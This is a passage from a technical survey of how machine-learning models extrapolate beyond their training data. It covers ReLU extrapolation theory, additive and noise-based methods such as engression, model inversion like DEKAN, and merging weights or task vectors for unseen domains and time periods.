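This quantity is the largest possible disagreement, within a distance $\delta$ of the training support $\mathcal{X}$, between two functions in the class that agree everywhere on $\mathcal{X}$. For linear functions it is 0. For functions whose slope never exceeds $L$ in size, it is $2L\delta$, because one function can rise at rate $L$ while the other falls at the same rate. For increasing functions it is infinite, because an increasing function can rise by any amount immediately after the last data point.

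### What networks do far from the data

Training selects one of the many functions that fit the data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked out which one for networks made of ReLU units, a very common design. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. As the input moves away from the origin in a straight line, each unit in a two-layer network switches on or off at most once. After the last switch, the network's output changes linearly.

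Xu and colleagues proved a limit on how far out this happens. Their theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared loss, in the idealised case of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. For every direction $v$ there is a slope $\beta_v$ such that

$$f\big((t+h)v\big)-f(tv)\;\to\;\beta_v\,h\qquad\text{as }t\to\infty,$$

and the slope is within $\epsilon$ of $\beta_v$ once $t$ is of order $1/\epsilon$. Ordinary networks of various depths and widths did the same in experiments, often very close to the data. When the researchers fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, the lines explained more than 99% of the variance every time.

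A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate only functions that are nearly linear along such rays. It failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. If the true function is $x^2$ and the data stop at $x=10$, a network that continued at its slope at that point, 20, would predict 300 at $x=20$ and 500 at $x=30$. The correct values are 400 and 900.

A network can extrapolate a linear function correctly, but only if the training data cover every direction. Formally, the support of the training distribution must contain a connected set that every ray from the origin passes through. The network then converges to the true function everywhere as the sample grows. In $d$ dimensions, $2d$ examples are enough if one lies along each of $d$ perpendicular directions and one along each opposite direction. Errors were much larger when some feature was always positive in training, or always had the same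 value. Ordinary linear regression needs only $d$ linearly independent examples, because it can represent only linear functions. Xu and colleagues suggest that missing directions are one reason spurious correlations cause trouble, as when every camel in the training set stands in a desert.

Which functions a network can extrapolate depends on its units. Networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function, extrapolated tanh when the training range was wide enough. Two-layer networks with squaring units extrapolated quadratics, but four-layer ones did not, because the extra layers produce higher powers.

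Designers can also build the difficult part of a calculation into the neural network. To find the shortest path through a road network, an algorithm repeatedly adds road lengths, which is a linear operation, and takes a minimum, which is nonlinear. If the architecture takes the minimum itself, the trainable parts only have to learn addition. With suitable designs, graph neural networks predicted well on graphs with sizes and structures not seen in training.

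Some models extrapolate with a constant rather than a straight line. Random forests, which average many decision trees, usually repeat the value at the edge of the data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that deep networks' predictions also often approach a constant as inputs move further from the training distribution. This constant tends to be the best guess the network could make without looking at the input. For a classifier trained with the usual log loss on equal numbers of dogs and horses, that guess is 50% for each. This goes against the common belief that networks are confidently wrong on strange inputs.

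The two findings can both hold, even though a line with a non-zero slope never settles to a constant, because inputs can be unusual in different ways. Xu and colleagues made inputs larger without limit, whereas a pencil sketch has pixel values in the same range as a photograph's and is unusual only in its pattern. The drift towards a constant is a useful warning, since low confidence may reveal an unfamiliar picture, but it doesn't help the classifier label that picture.

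### Adding up separate effects

Dong and Ma turned the additive answer to the drug problem into a theorem. Take the class of functions $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ can be anything at all. Let $P$ be the source distribution and $Q$ the target. The error ratio

$$\tau=\sup_{f,g\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}$$

is the most by which a disagreement between two such functions can grow from source to target. If $g$ is the truth and $f$ the trained model, the disagreement is the model's error. For features with finitely many values,

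$$\tau\;\le\;\frac{2}{\lambda_2}\;\max_{i,t}\frac{Q(x_i=t)}{P(x_i=t)}.$$

The maximum concerns single values. Every feature value that occurs in the target must also occur in the source, and not too rarely. The number $\lambda_2$ measures how well the source combinations link those values. It is computed from a graph with one node for each value of each feature. Two nodes are connected if that combination occurs in the source, with its probability as the weight. $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from this graph (the normalised signless Laplacian), and it is zero when the graph splits into separate pieces.

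The drug data form a chain of four nodes: "first drug taken", "second not taken", "first not taken", "second taken". With equal numbers of patients in the three groups, $\lambda_2=1/2$. If the target consists only of patients on both drugs, each "taken" value has probability 1 in the target and 1/3 in the source. The bound is therefore $\tau\le 2\times2\times3=12$, while the exact ratio is 9. An additive model must satisfy $f(1,1)=f(1,0)+f(0,1)-f(0,0)$, so three errors of 0.1 can add up to 0.3, which raises the squared error from 0.01 to 0.09.

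Without the patients who took neither drug, the chain splits into two parts. Each value of each variable still occurs in the data, but the additive model now implies only that $f(0,0)+f(1,1)=5$. A picture collection with only photographed dogs and sketched horses has the same problem, since its pictures can't be used to separate the effect of the animal from the effect of the style. Adding photographed horses would connect the two parts.

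Dong and Ma also proved results for continuous features with Gaussian distributions. Each feature, or each of two groups of features, must have the same distribution in source and target, and no feature may be an exact linear combination of the others. They give the example of predicting lightning from rainfall and temperature. The rainy season coincides with the winter cold on the west coast of the United States but much less so on the east coast, although the two coasts have a similar range of temperatures. A model trained in the west would be applied to new combinations of familiar values in the east. But if lightning requires heat and moisture together, the true function is not additive and the guarantee weakens quickly. Let $\epsilon$ be the squared error of the best additive model, averaged over source and target. The bound on the target error is $(8\tau+4)\epsilon$ plus $4\tau$ times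 the source error. At $\tau=9$, $\epsilon$ is multiplied by 76.

This theorem does not cover the leave-one-domain-out test on PACS. When sketches are held out, the training data contains none, so the style is a new value rather than a new combination of known values, and the ratio $Q/P$ is infinite. *SEDGE* (2026), which constructs data for new combinations of specifications, also requires every value of each specification to appear in the training data. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* considers inputs outside the support more generally, such as dogs from unseen camera angles, but gives the learner source data and one or a few target samples. A large pretrained model may already have seen sketches of other things, in which case the held-out sketches would be new combinations rather than a new style.

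### Noise that enters before the nonlinearity

Noise can contain information about regions without data. Standard regression assumes $Y=g(X)+\eta$, where the noise $\eta$ is added to the output of the function $g$. Shen and Meinshausen instead consider $Y=g(X+\eta)$, where the noise is added to the input.

Suppose $g(u)=u^2$, the training inputs run up to 10, and the noise lies between $-2$ and 2. If the noise is added to the input before applying $g$, the responses at $x=10$ range from $8^2=64$ to $12^2=144$. The largest responses then show the value of $g(12)$, although no training input exceeds 10. If the noise is added after applying $g$, the responses at $x=10$ range from 98 to 102 and give no information about $g(12)$.

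Their theorem for bounded noise assumes that $g$ is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, smooth and nonlinear, that the noise is symmetric between $-\eta_{\max}$ and $\eta_{\max}$, and that the training inputs cover everything up to $x_{\max}$. With unlimited data, their method then recovers

$$\tilde g(x)=g(x)\quad\text{for all }x\le x_{\max}+\eta_{\max}.$$

The function is determined over a wider range when there is more noise, and everywhere when the noise is unbounded. Under the same assumptions, the extrapolation uncertainty of the standard model is infinite.

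To use this information, a method has to fit the whole distribution of responses. Least squares fits only their average and discards the rest. Engression, as Shen and Meinshausen call their method, trains a network $g(x,\varepsilon)$ that takes a random number $\varepsilon$ as an extra input, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,|Y-g(X,\varepsilon)|-\tfrac12\,|g(X,\varepsilon)-g(X,\varepsilon')|\,\Big]$$

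where $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are independent draws. The first term pulls the network's samples towards the observed responses. The second rewards spread, without which every sample would collapse to the median.

One experiment compared engression with ordinary regression on air-quality data. Networks with 3 to 9 layers were trained to predict nitrogen oxides from hydrocarbon levels, using only the lowest quarter of the hydrocarbon readings. Each was trained ten times from different random starting points. The ordinary regression networks fitted the training range well, but their predictions scattered in all directions beyond it, and those of deeper networks scattered more. The engression networks' predictions stayed close to the data for some distance beyond the training range, then diverged moderately.

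If the noise is added after the function is applied, engression gives the wrong function, but a predictable one. Shen and Meinshausen analysed a quadratic function observed at only two inputs, where infinitely many quadratics fit the average responses equally well. With this kind of noise, engression converges to the straight line through the two averages. For $y=x+x^2$ observed at $x=1$ and $x=3$, that line is $5x-3$, which gives 47 at $x=10$, while the true value is 110.

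Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, apply the idea to the drug problem. Their training data contain only one active input at a time, such as single drugs or single-gene changes, and they aim to predict the effects of combinations. A simple case of their model is $Y=g(\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\eta)$, where $\eta$ is noise and the nonlinear function $g$ allows interactions. If $g$ is strictly increasing and the noise has a wide enough range, the single-drug data determine $g$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and therefore the response to both drugs together.

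Suppose each patient's response is $e^{\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\eta}-1$, and the clinic's 0, 2 and 3 were median responses. Then $\beta_1=\ln3$ and $\beta_2=\ln4$, and the median response to both drugs is $3\times4-1=11$, as in the last row of the table. A patient on the second drug alone whose noise is $\ln3$ also has a response of 11. Responses are three times as spread out with the first drug as with neither, and four times as spread out with the second. An additive model with ordinary noise has equal spread in all three groups, so the clinic can compare the two models without giving anyone both drugs. It can't rule out every alternative, since the effects might add while each drug also makes responses more variable.

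Šola and colleagues report that the method predicts unseen combinations in synthetic and real data. Their neural-network implementation does not enforce all the theorem's assumptions. The user must also choose the number of interaction terms, and it is hard to tell from single-drug data whether that choice matters. Checking this requires a test set of drug combinations, which is the kind of data that was missing.

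Other methods make an assumption about the function's regularity rather than about the noise. *ANGLE* (2026), which extends engression to angles, relies on analytic functions. Two analytic functions that agree exactly on a suitable training region agree everywhere on the connected domain. If they agree only approximately, even a small difference can grow. The sine and its Taylor polynomial are both analytic, but they differ by 0.007 inside the window and by almost 12 outside it.

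*Progression* (2024) makes assumptions about the edge of the data. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large observations, to approximate how the response depends on the inputs near the boundary of the sample. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) similarly approximates the tail of an input's distribution with a standard curve, the generalised Pareto distribution. These methods suit problems such as predicting the effects of a flood larger than any on record. It is less obvious how they would help a model trained on photographs handle sketches, because sketches are not just photographs with unusually large or small input values.

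### A known example plus a known difference

A model trained on inputs between 20 and 40 has never seen 45. It has seen 30, though, and it has seen pairs of inputs that are 15 apart. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, use this to turn a new input into a new combination of familiar things. They write each input as an anchor $x'$ from the training set plus a difference $\Delta x=x-x'$, and train a predictor of the form

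$$h(x)=\langle f(\Delta x),\,g(x')\rangle$$

where $f$ and $g$ are networks that output vectors of the same length, and the brackets denote the sum of the products of their entries.

The data can be arranged in a table with a row for each difference and a column for each anchor. The training data fill part of the table, and the test inputs are in an empty corner. If the table has low rank, meaning that every entry is a sum of a few products of a row number and a column number, then the filled part can determine the corner. For example, a two-by-two table of rank one with entries $a$, $b$ and $c$ must have $bc/a$ in the last cell. A sine wave gives a table of rank two, and the function $2^x$ gives a table of rank one because $2^{\Delta x+x'}=2^{\Delta x}\cdot2^{x'}$.

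Their guarantee has three conditions. The training pairs must cover all but one block of the table, up to a factor $\kappa$. The true function must have the product form, with values no larger than $M$. And the vectors must vary in all their dimensions on the covered part, by at least an amount $\sigma^2$. If the training error is no more than $\sigma^2/4\kappa$, then

$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{training error}\times\kappa^2\Big(1+64\,\frac{M^4}{\sigma^4}\Big).$$

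Even in a mild case, with $\kappa=2$ and $M/\sigma=2$, the factor is 4,100. The theorem shows that extrapolation is possible under these conditions, but the experiments are better evidence of how well it works.

In one experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to push an object to goals on one side of a table and was tested on goals on the other side. The average final distance from the goal was 0.02 with this method, 0.258 with an ordinary network and 0.012 for the expert demonstrations. A network given anchors and differences but lacking the product form got 0.159, so the product form itself matters. On the easier task of reaching a goal without an object, a linear model did as well as this method, at 0.007. With a simulated hand grasping and moving a ball, the error fell from 0.331 to 0.147 but was still four times the expert's.

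The method handled periodic functions well but polynomials badly, even though polynomials also have low-rank tables. A quadratic, for example, needs only three products. A low-rank table is evidently not enough for training to find the right function. Predictions were also accurate only up to about one width of the training range beyond its edge. If the training inputs run from 20 to 40, that means up to about 60. At 65, even the nearest anchor is 25 away, whereas no two training inputs are more than 20 apart.

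All of this requires a representation in which subtraction makes sense, as it does for positions and masses. For a grasping task, Netanyahu and colleagues first compressed each object's three-dimensional shape into a few numbers. Subtracting the pixels of a photographed horse from those of a sketched one gives a difference that has little to do with style, and adding it to a photograph of a dog would not produce a sketch of the dog.

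### Recombining the parts of a picture

*Compositional Conservatism* (2024) interprets the method of Netanyahu and colleagues as a special case of compositional generalisation, in which separate functions process the parts of an input and another function combines the results. Wiedemer and colleagues studied the general form in 2023. According to *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024), Wiedemer and colleagues' class of models is broader than Dong and Ma's, and both sets of guarantees cover new combinations of values that have each occurred before.

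These results start from inputs that someone has already divided into parts. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, prove that a model can sometimes find the parts itself, from unlabelled images. They assume that hidden variables $z$, such as the positions of objects, produce each image through a decoder that adds up one image per object:

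$$f(z)=\sum_{B}f^{(B)}(z_B)$$

where $z_B$ contains the variables of object $B$. An encoder turns images into variables, and a decoder with the same additive form turns them back into images. Suppose it reconstructs every training image perfectly. Under further conditions on the decoder and the data, each group of learned variables then corresponds to exactly one object, and the decoder also produces the right image for every new combination of object positions that each occurred in training.

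The researchers tested this on small images of two balls that moved up and down. No training image had both balls in the upper half. An additive decoder could still produce such images, unlike a decoder without the additive form. On a score based on rank correlation, which measured how well the learned variables matched the true heights in these unseen images, the additive model averaged 89.5 out of 100 and the other 73.7. Both models reconstructed the training images with very small errors, so good reconstruction could not be used to tell which one would extrapolate.

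The conditions exclude many ordinary pictures. When one ball passes in front of another, it hides part of the one behind, so the image is no longer a sum. The training positions also have to form one connected region. If the balls are always either both low or both high, with nothing in between, the model may swap the two balls' variables from one region to the other. In experiments with disconnected regions, the model matched the true positions less well. Linear decoders are also excluded because they let the model mix the hidden variables without changing any image, even though linear functions were the easiest case when the inputs were known. Some new combinations may also not correspond to any reasonable picture.

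*Compositional Risk Minimization* relaxes the requirement that images add up pixel by pixel. It instead assumes additive energies, which are scores whose sum determines how probable an image is, and uses them to classify unseen combinations. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) notes that existing guarantees each depend on a particular structure and proposes a general criterion. When two models agree on all the attributes in the training data, certain equations relate them, and the models agree on an unseen attribute exactly when those equations also hold for that attribute. Using the criterion requires knowing or assuming that the equations hold for the unseen attribute.

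### The convex hull as a test of novelty

None of these conditions depends on whether a new input lies in the convex hull of the training examples. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) nevertheless proposed the hull as a practical test of whether a prediction requires extrapolation. A linear programme checks whether the new point is a weighted average of the training points, with no negative weights. According to the paper, the test becomes useless when there are more dimensions than examples.

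Image data are usually in that situation. The hull of the 6,062 PACS pictures that are not sketches has at most 6,061 dimensions, so it has no volume in a space of 150,528 pixel values. A new photograph falls outside it just as a sketch does, so the test can't show which is unfamiliar.

Because new points rarely fall inside the hull, Balestriero and colleagues concluded that interpolation can't explain why good models succeed. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also describes image classification as extrapolation in this sense, even with only 64 features per image, but calls its extent "significant yet limited". Pixel values are bounded, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the hull. An image's distance from the hull might therefore be more informative than whether it lies outside, though pixel distance is a poor measure of a change in style.

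The hull test can also classify a new combination as interpolation. In the two-ball experiment, with heights from 0 to 1, the training set included every pair of heights except those with both balls above 0.5. The pair (0.6, 0.6) never occurred, but it lies within the hull of the training heights because it is the average of two pairs that did, (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9). The decoder without the additive form could not produce images of this kind.

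The result also depends on the choice of features. For a model trained on inputs between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the input 7 is outside the hull. If the model receives $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ instead of $x$, 7 gives the same two numbers as $7-2\pi\approx0.72$, which is inside the training window. These features are right if the data come from a sine wave but wrong if they come from its Taylor polynomial, and the two are almost indistinguishable on the training window.

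## What can be recovered when only trained models remain?

A hospital that deletes its scans may keep the classifier it trained on them, and that classifier still contains information about the scans. Some researchers run the network backwards to generate substitute images, then train a new model on those. Others skip the images and combine the weights of several networks directly. In the running example, three classifiers are available, one trained on photographs, one on paintings and one on cartoons, and the goal is to classify sketches.

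### Running a network backwards

Inversion keeps a trained network's weights fixed and changes the input image, the reverse of ordinary training. It starts from random noise and a chosen label, such as "horse", and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent until the network classifies the image as a horse.

This alone produces useless pictures, because a network will confidently label many patterns that look like nothing at all. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, got much better ones by using numbers that many networks store anyway. A batch-normalisation layer rescales the signals passing through a network, and during training it keeps a running mean and variance of those signals. Together these records summarise how the training pictures looked to each layer. The method, called DeepInversion, looks for a batch of images $\hat x$ that minimises

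$$\mathcal{L}(\hat x,y)+\mathcal{R}_{\text{prior}}(\hat x)+\alpha\sum_{l}\Big(\|\mu_l(\hat x)-\hat\mu_l\|_2+\|\sigma_l^2(\hat x)-\hat\sigma_l^2\|_2\Big)$$

The first term is small when the network assigns the chosen labels $y$. The second penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The sum measures how far the batch's mean and variance at each layer $l$ are from the stored values $\hat\mu_l$ and $\hat\sigma_l^2$. If a unit averaged 0.4 on the training photographs but averages 2 on the generated batch, the optimisation pushes the images towards ones that bring the average closer to 0.4.

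Yin and colleagues tested the images by distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one (the teacher). The teacher had been trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and the student started from random weights.

| What the inversion loss contained | Student's accuracy on real pictures |
|---|---|
| Class label only | 13.6% |
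| Also the penalty on unnatural pixels | 30.0% |
| Also the stored statistics | 91.4% |
| Also a reward for images on which teacher and student disagree | 93.3% |
| (The teacher itself) | 95.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the stored statistics. On ImageNet, a student trained for a long run on 140,000 inverted images reached 73.8% accuracy, against its teacher's 77.3%. In a shorter run, the same images gave 68.0%, while 127,000 real photographs from an unrelated collection gave 72.3%. Someone with any reasonably similar photographs may therefore get better results by distilling with those. Inversion was also slow. Producing 215,000 images took 2,800 hours on a graphics processor, or about 260 with a faster scheme that began at low resolution.

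In all these experiments, the student's test images came from the same distribution as the teacher's training data, so the images used to train the student only had to replace that lost data.

### DEKAN: images that two teachers recognise

Frikha and colleagues extended inversion to unseen domains with a method called DEKAN. It has three stages.

**One set of images per domain.** DEKAN inverts each teacher $T_i$ separately. The loss has the same three parts as DeepInversion's, but allows some slack in the statistics:

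$$L_M(\hat x)=\sum_l\max\big(\|\mu_l(\hat x)-\hat\mu_l\|_2-\delta_l,\,0\big)+\sum_l\max\big(\|\sigma^2_l(\hat x)-\hat\sigma^2_l\|_2-\gamma_l,\,0\big)$$

Deviations smaller than the margins $\delta_l$ and $\gamma_l$ incur no penalty, which makes the images more varied. The result is a synthetic set $D^i$ for each source domain.

**Images that combine two domains.** For each ordered pair of domains $a$ and $b$, DEKAN makes new images from noise by minimising

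$$\sum_{k\in\{a,b\}}L_C\big(T_k(\hat x),\,y\big)\;+\;\beta_1\,L_R(\hat x)\;+\;\beta_2\,L^{ab}_{M}(\hat x)$$

where $L_C$ is the classification loss and $L_R$ the penalty on unnatural pixels. Both teachers must assign the chosen label. The last term again matches means and variances, but to different targets. To find them, DEKAN feeds the synthetic images from domain $b$ through the teacher for domain $a$ and records the statistics at each layer. If $a$ is photographs and $b$ is cartoons, the targets describe how cartoons look to a network that learned from photographs. Swapping $a$ and $b$ gives different targets, so three source domains yield six combined sets.

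A single student learns from all nine sets. For an image from one domain, its target is the output of that domain's teacher. For a combined image, the target is the average of the two teachers' outputs, so if they give "horse" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the student's target is 0.8. Training minimises the difference between the student's output probabilities and the target probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

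Frikha and colleagues tested DEKAN on PACS and on Digits, a set of four digit-image datasets. The hardest of the four, SVHN, contains street photographs of house numbers. Each column below gives the accuracy when the domain it names was unseen.

| Method | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | PACS average | SVHN | Digits average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the teachers' predictions | 79.9 | 65.4 | 96.4 | 79.5 | 80.3 | 31.3 | 67.8 |
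| Most confident teacher | 82.3 | 66.0 | 96.6 | 76.9 | 80.4 | 30.5 | 68.0 |
| Student without combined images | 82.1 | 72.1 | 95.6 | 73.8 | 80.9 | 36.7 | 70.2 |
| DEKAN | 83.0 | 75.9 | 96.3 | 80.2 | 83.9 | 39.2 | 71.6 |
| ERM on the real source images | 86.0 | 81.8 | 96.8 | 80.4 | 86.2 | 50.1 | 75.0 |

On PACS, DEKAN closed about 60% of the gap between the best ensemble and training on the real images. On Digits, it closed about half. The combined images added 3.0 points on PACS and 1.4 on Digits.

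The results vary widely between test sets, though. On sketches, the combined images appear to add 6.4 points, but the student trained without them did unusually badly there, and averaging the three teachers' predictions came within 0.7 points of DEKAN. DEKAN's clearest success was on cartoons, where it beat the better ensemble by almost 10 points. On SVHN it was still 11 points below ERM, and on MNIST, the easiest of the digit collections, it scored 94.6% against 98.5% for the most confident teacher.

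### How far this counts as extrapolation

DEKAN's losses don't push images away from all the source domains. The combined images have to suit two existing teachers, and the second stage sets its tolerance by the distance between the two domains' statistics. At the widest setting, images that match domain $a$'s statistics incur no penalty. Frikha and colleagues plotted the student's internal representations and found that, for most classes, the combined images lay between the real images of the two domains. They suggest that the method works because it bridges this gap. If extrapolation means reaching domains that no blend of the source domains would yield, DEKAN mostly interpolates. It can help on sketches if a feature shared by photographs and cartoons, such as an outline, also appears in sketches, but it has no way to produce a property that was absent from all three teachers' training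 data.

All the networks, including the teachers and the student, started from ImageNet training, so the student had learned from over a million real photographs before it saw a synthetic one. Yin and colleagues started their students from random weights, which makes theirs the cleaner test of how much a student can learn from inverted images. These experiments don't show how a DEKAN student would do without ImageNet training.

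Relying on stored statistics is a practical problem because many current image models are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and usually have no batch-normalisation layers to store them. *Provable Sparse Inversion and Token Relabel Enhanced One-shot Federated Learning with ViTs* (Shen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to invert such models without stored statistics. The method stops optimising the patches that receive the least attention in the network, since these tend to fill up with meaningless background, and uses an ensemble of the available models to relabel them.

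The test used ten owners, who each trained a model and sent it to a server once. On OfficeHome, with the classes spread very unevenly between owners, the server's model improved on low baselines, reaching 32.8% compared with 23.9% for a version of DeepInversion and 17.6% for averaging the weights. On another dataset, with classes spread more evenly, DeepInversion did slightly better. The owners differed in which classes they had, and the test did not hold out a domain, so it is evidence that inversion can work on transformers but not that it helps them with unfamiliar styles.

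### What inversion does to the privacy argument

Privacy is one reason to share a model instead of the data. But if a researcher can generate useful training images from a hospital's model, so can anyone else who obtains it. The stored statistics are averages over the whole training set, and no term in the loss rewards copying a particular scan, so exact reproduction is less likely but still possible. Frikha and colleagues leave differential privacy, a family of techniques that limit how much a model can reveal about any one person, to future work. Until someone adds such a guarantee, "data-free" means only that the developer receives no training data, and patients' information may still be exposed.

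In *Federated Domain Generalization with Latent Space Inversion*, Palakkadavath, Le and colleagues (2025) avoid generating images because inverted images may closely resemble the originals. Each data owner, or client, first sends the server only the last layer of its network and one batch-normalisation layer. The server inverts these into vectors like those the rest of the network would produce from an image, 512 numbers long for PACS. It then trains a translator that turns vectors typical of one client into vectors typical of another, and sends this translator to the clients. Each client continues training on its own data, with a penalty when translating an image's vector changes that vector much. This is meant to make the clients' representations alike without sharing any images.

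The protection is only partial. The last layer alone is probably too little to reconstruct an image from, but in every later round the clients also send the server the rest of their network's parameters, rescaled by importance. On PACS that network is a ResNet-50, which uses batch normalisation throughout, so a dishonest server may have more than the last layer to reconstruct images from.

The method averaged 88.2% on unseen PACS domains, against 82.3% for FedAvg, the standard procedure of repeatedly averaging clients' weights. Most of that difference does not come from inversion, since the system still scored 86.8% with both the translator and the importance weighting switched off. The translator alone raised this to 87.9%, but on OfficeHome it raised the score only from 69.7% to 69.8%. Comparisons with rival methods are even less reliable, because the strongest rival had a published PACS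 score of 87.9% but Palakkadavath and colleagues got 80.7% when they ran its code. Like other federated methods, this one also cannot be used once the data are gone.

### Averaging weights and adding task vectors

The other approach needs no images. If networks with weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$ share an architecture, one can average the weights to get a single network. This usually fails for networks trained independently. Suppose two networks compute the same function with two hidden units, one for manes and one for tails, but in opposite order. Averaging them gives two identical units, each with weights halfway between those of the mane detector and the tail detector.

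Networks fine-tuned from the same starting point normally keep their units in the same order. *RISE* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that the error often does not rise along a straight line between such networks' weights. Distillation does not require a shared starting point. Yin and colleagues transferred knowledge between networks of different designs, so inversion remains an option for models with unrelated histories.

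Many merging methods use the task vector, the difference $\tau_i=\theta_i-\theta_0$ between a fine-tuned network and the pretrained network it came from. The merged network is

$$\theta=\theta_0+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i$$

With $\lambda=1/n$ this is the ordinary average. With $\lambda=1$, a procedure known as task arithmetic, the changes add up.

*Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging* reports the broadest test of merging on unseen domains. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder separately on each domain of eight datasets and ran the leave-one-domain-out test on the merged networks. They fixed $\lambda$ at 1 because tuning it would have required target data. The figures here are for the smallest encoder.

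| Method | PACS | DomainNet | Terra Incognita | Skin lesions | Average of 8 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 94.9 | 56.1 | 22.7 | 23.1 | 55.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 93.4 | 5.4 | 40.5 | 32.2 | 42.5 |
| TIES | 95.8 | 53.2 | 47.0 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| SCORE | 95.7 | 58.7 | 46.9 | 50.1 | 65.7 |
| Network trained on the target domain | 99.8 | 74.4 | 82.2 | 61.3 | 78.6 |

Task arithmetic collapsed on DomainNet, probably because it overshot. Networks trained on different styles of the same objects change in similar ways, which the researchers confirmed by measuring the overlap between their task vectors. If five networks all change by $\tau$, adding their changes gives $\theta_0+5\tau$, far beyond anything training produced. The damage was small on PACS, which has only three source domains. The comparison left out ordinary averaging, which also needs no tuning and would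 not overshoot in this way.

TIES reduces conflict by discarding small changes and averaging only those that move a weight in the same direction as the majority. SCORE, the paper's own method, rewrites all the task vectors in a shared set of directions. In each resulting matrix, the diagonal entries show how strongly a network uses each direction, and the other entries show how it mixes them. SCORE removes the extreme off-diagonal entries before adding the matrices together. When those entries were kept, average accuracy fell to 7.6%.

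SCORE beat the next-best merging method by 0.7 points and an ensemble of the separate networks by 1.1, while running only one network. It beat unmodified CLIP, which needs only the class names, by 10 points on average. Over three quarters of that lead came from wildlife camera, skin lesion and retinal images, and on PACS the lead was less than a point. Merging is therefore most useful where the general-purpose model is weak and the separate networks have learned something it lacks. Even there, the merged network was far behind one trained on the target domain.

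Other evidence on merging is less favourable. *MERGETUNE* (2026) reports that TIES and a related method were unstable on altered versions of ImageNet and got much worse under the harder shifts. *Merging Smarter, Generalizing Better* (2025) also found that existing merging methods generalise poorly out of distribution, though removing the less important parts of the task vectors helped.

### Going beyond the trained weights

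An average of weights stays between the networks it combines. Weight-space extrapolation continues past them, along the line from one network to another. *EpiCoDe* (2025) describes this as merging in reverse. Suppose the current network $\theta_1$ happens to be a blend of an earlier network $\theta_0$ and an unknown better one $\theta^*$, so that $\theta_1=(1-a)\theta_0+a\theta^*$. Then

$$\theta^*=\theta_0+\frac{\theta_1-\theta_0}{a}$$

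For $a=1/2$ this is $2\theta_1-\theta_0$, which has the same form as the imaginary domain $2P_2-P_1$ in risk extrapolation. The algebra is simple, but it can't show that $\theta^*$ exists or determine the value of $a$.

In a small experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, combining two task vectors with the right coefficients worked almost as well as fine-tuning on the target. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones in Colored MNIST. The target's link between colour and label was similar to that in the first of two datasets and conflicted with that in the second. The network fine-tuned on the first dataset scored 88.1% on the target, and the one fine-tuned on the second scored 45.1%. Adding 1.2 times the first task vector and subtracting 0.6 times the second gave 91.7%, compared with 92.2% from fine-tuning on the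 target itself.

But the researchers found those coefficients by trying every combination on a grid and scoring each on the target. They prove, for a simplified one-layer transformer, that suitable coefficients exist unless every available task is irrelevant to the target. The formula for the coefficients depends on how strongly each task correlates with the target. Someone without target data does not know those correlations, so they cannot use the formula to find the coefficients.

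### Time as a direction

Time seems the most promising case for extrapolation because time periods have an order. In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) fine-tuned versions of the language model T5 on text from single years or months and computed a task vector for each, which they call a time vector. Vectors for neighbouring periods pointed in more similar directions, and the wider the angle between two vectors, the worse a model from one period tended to do on text from the other.

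Averaging the networks trained on the first and last years worked well for the missing years between them on one task, classifying political affiliation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two original models scored 0.69 and 0.70 on those years, the averaged network scored 0.78, and models trained on the year being tested scored 0.83. The averaging required no data from the missing years. On news summarisation, however, the averaged network was barely better than the first-year model.

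Averaging every year's vector to make one model for all periods failed. On political affiliation this gave 0.61, below the 0.71 of the best single-year model and the 0.79 of a model trained on all the years together. (These scores come from a smaller version of T5.)

For future years, Nylund and colleagues used an analogy. They had a model $\tau_j$ trained on labelled examples from year $j$, plus two models trained on unlabelled text, one from year $j$ and one from the later year $k$. They estimated the missing vector as

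$$\tau_k\approx\alpha_1\tau_j+\big(\alpha_2\tau_k^{\text{LM}}-\alpha_3\tau_j^{\text{LM}}\big)$$

The bracketed term represents how language changed between the two years. Adding it generally improved results with larger models, and the gains were greater for distant years. But the method requires text from the target year, so it is a form of domain adaptation. The researchers also tried 324 combinations of coefficients and reported the best one for each target. Rescaling $\tau_j$ alone, with no information about the later year, also helped on many tasks, so some of the gain probably comes from choosing a good scale on the test data and has little to do with time.

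Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, removed these advantages. Their methods could use only past networks, with no future data even for choosing settings. One of them continued the most recent change:

$$\tilde\theta=\theta_t+\alpha\,\frac{\theta_t-\theta_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t}$$

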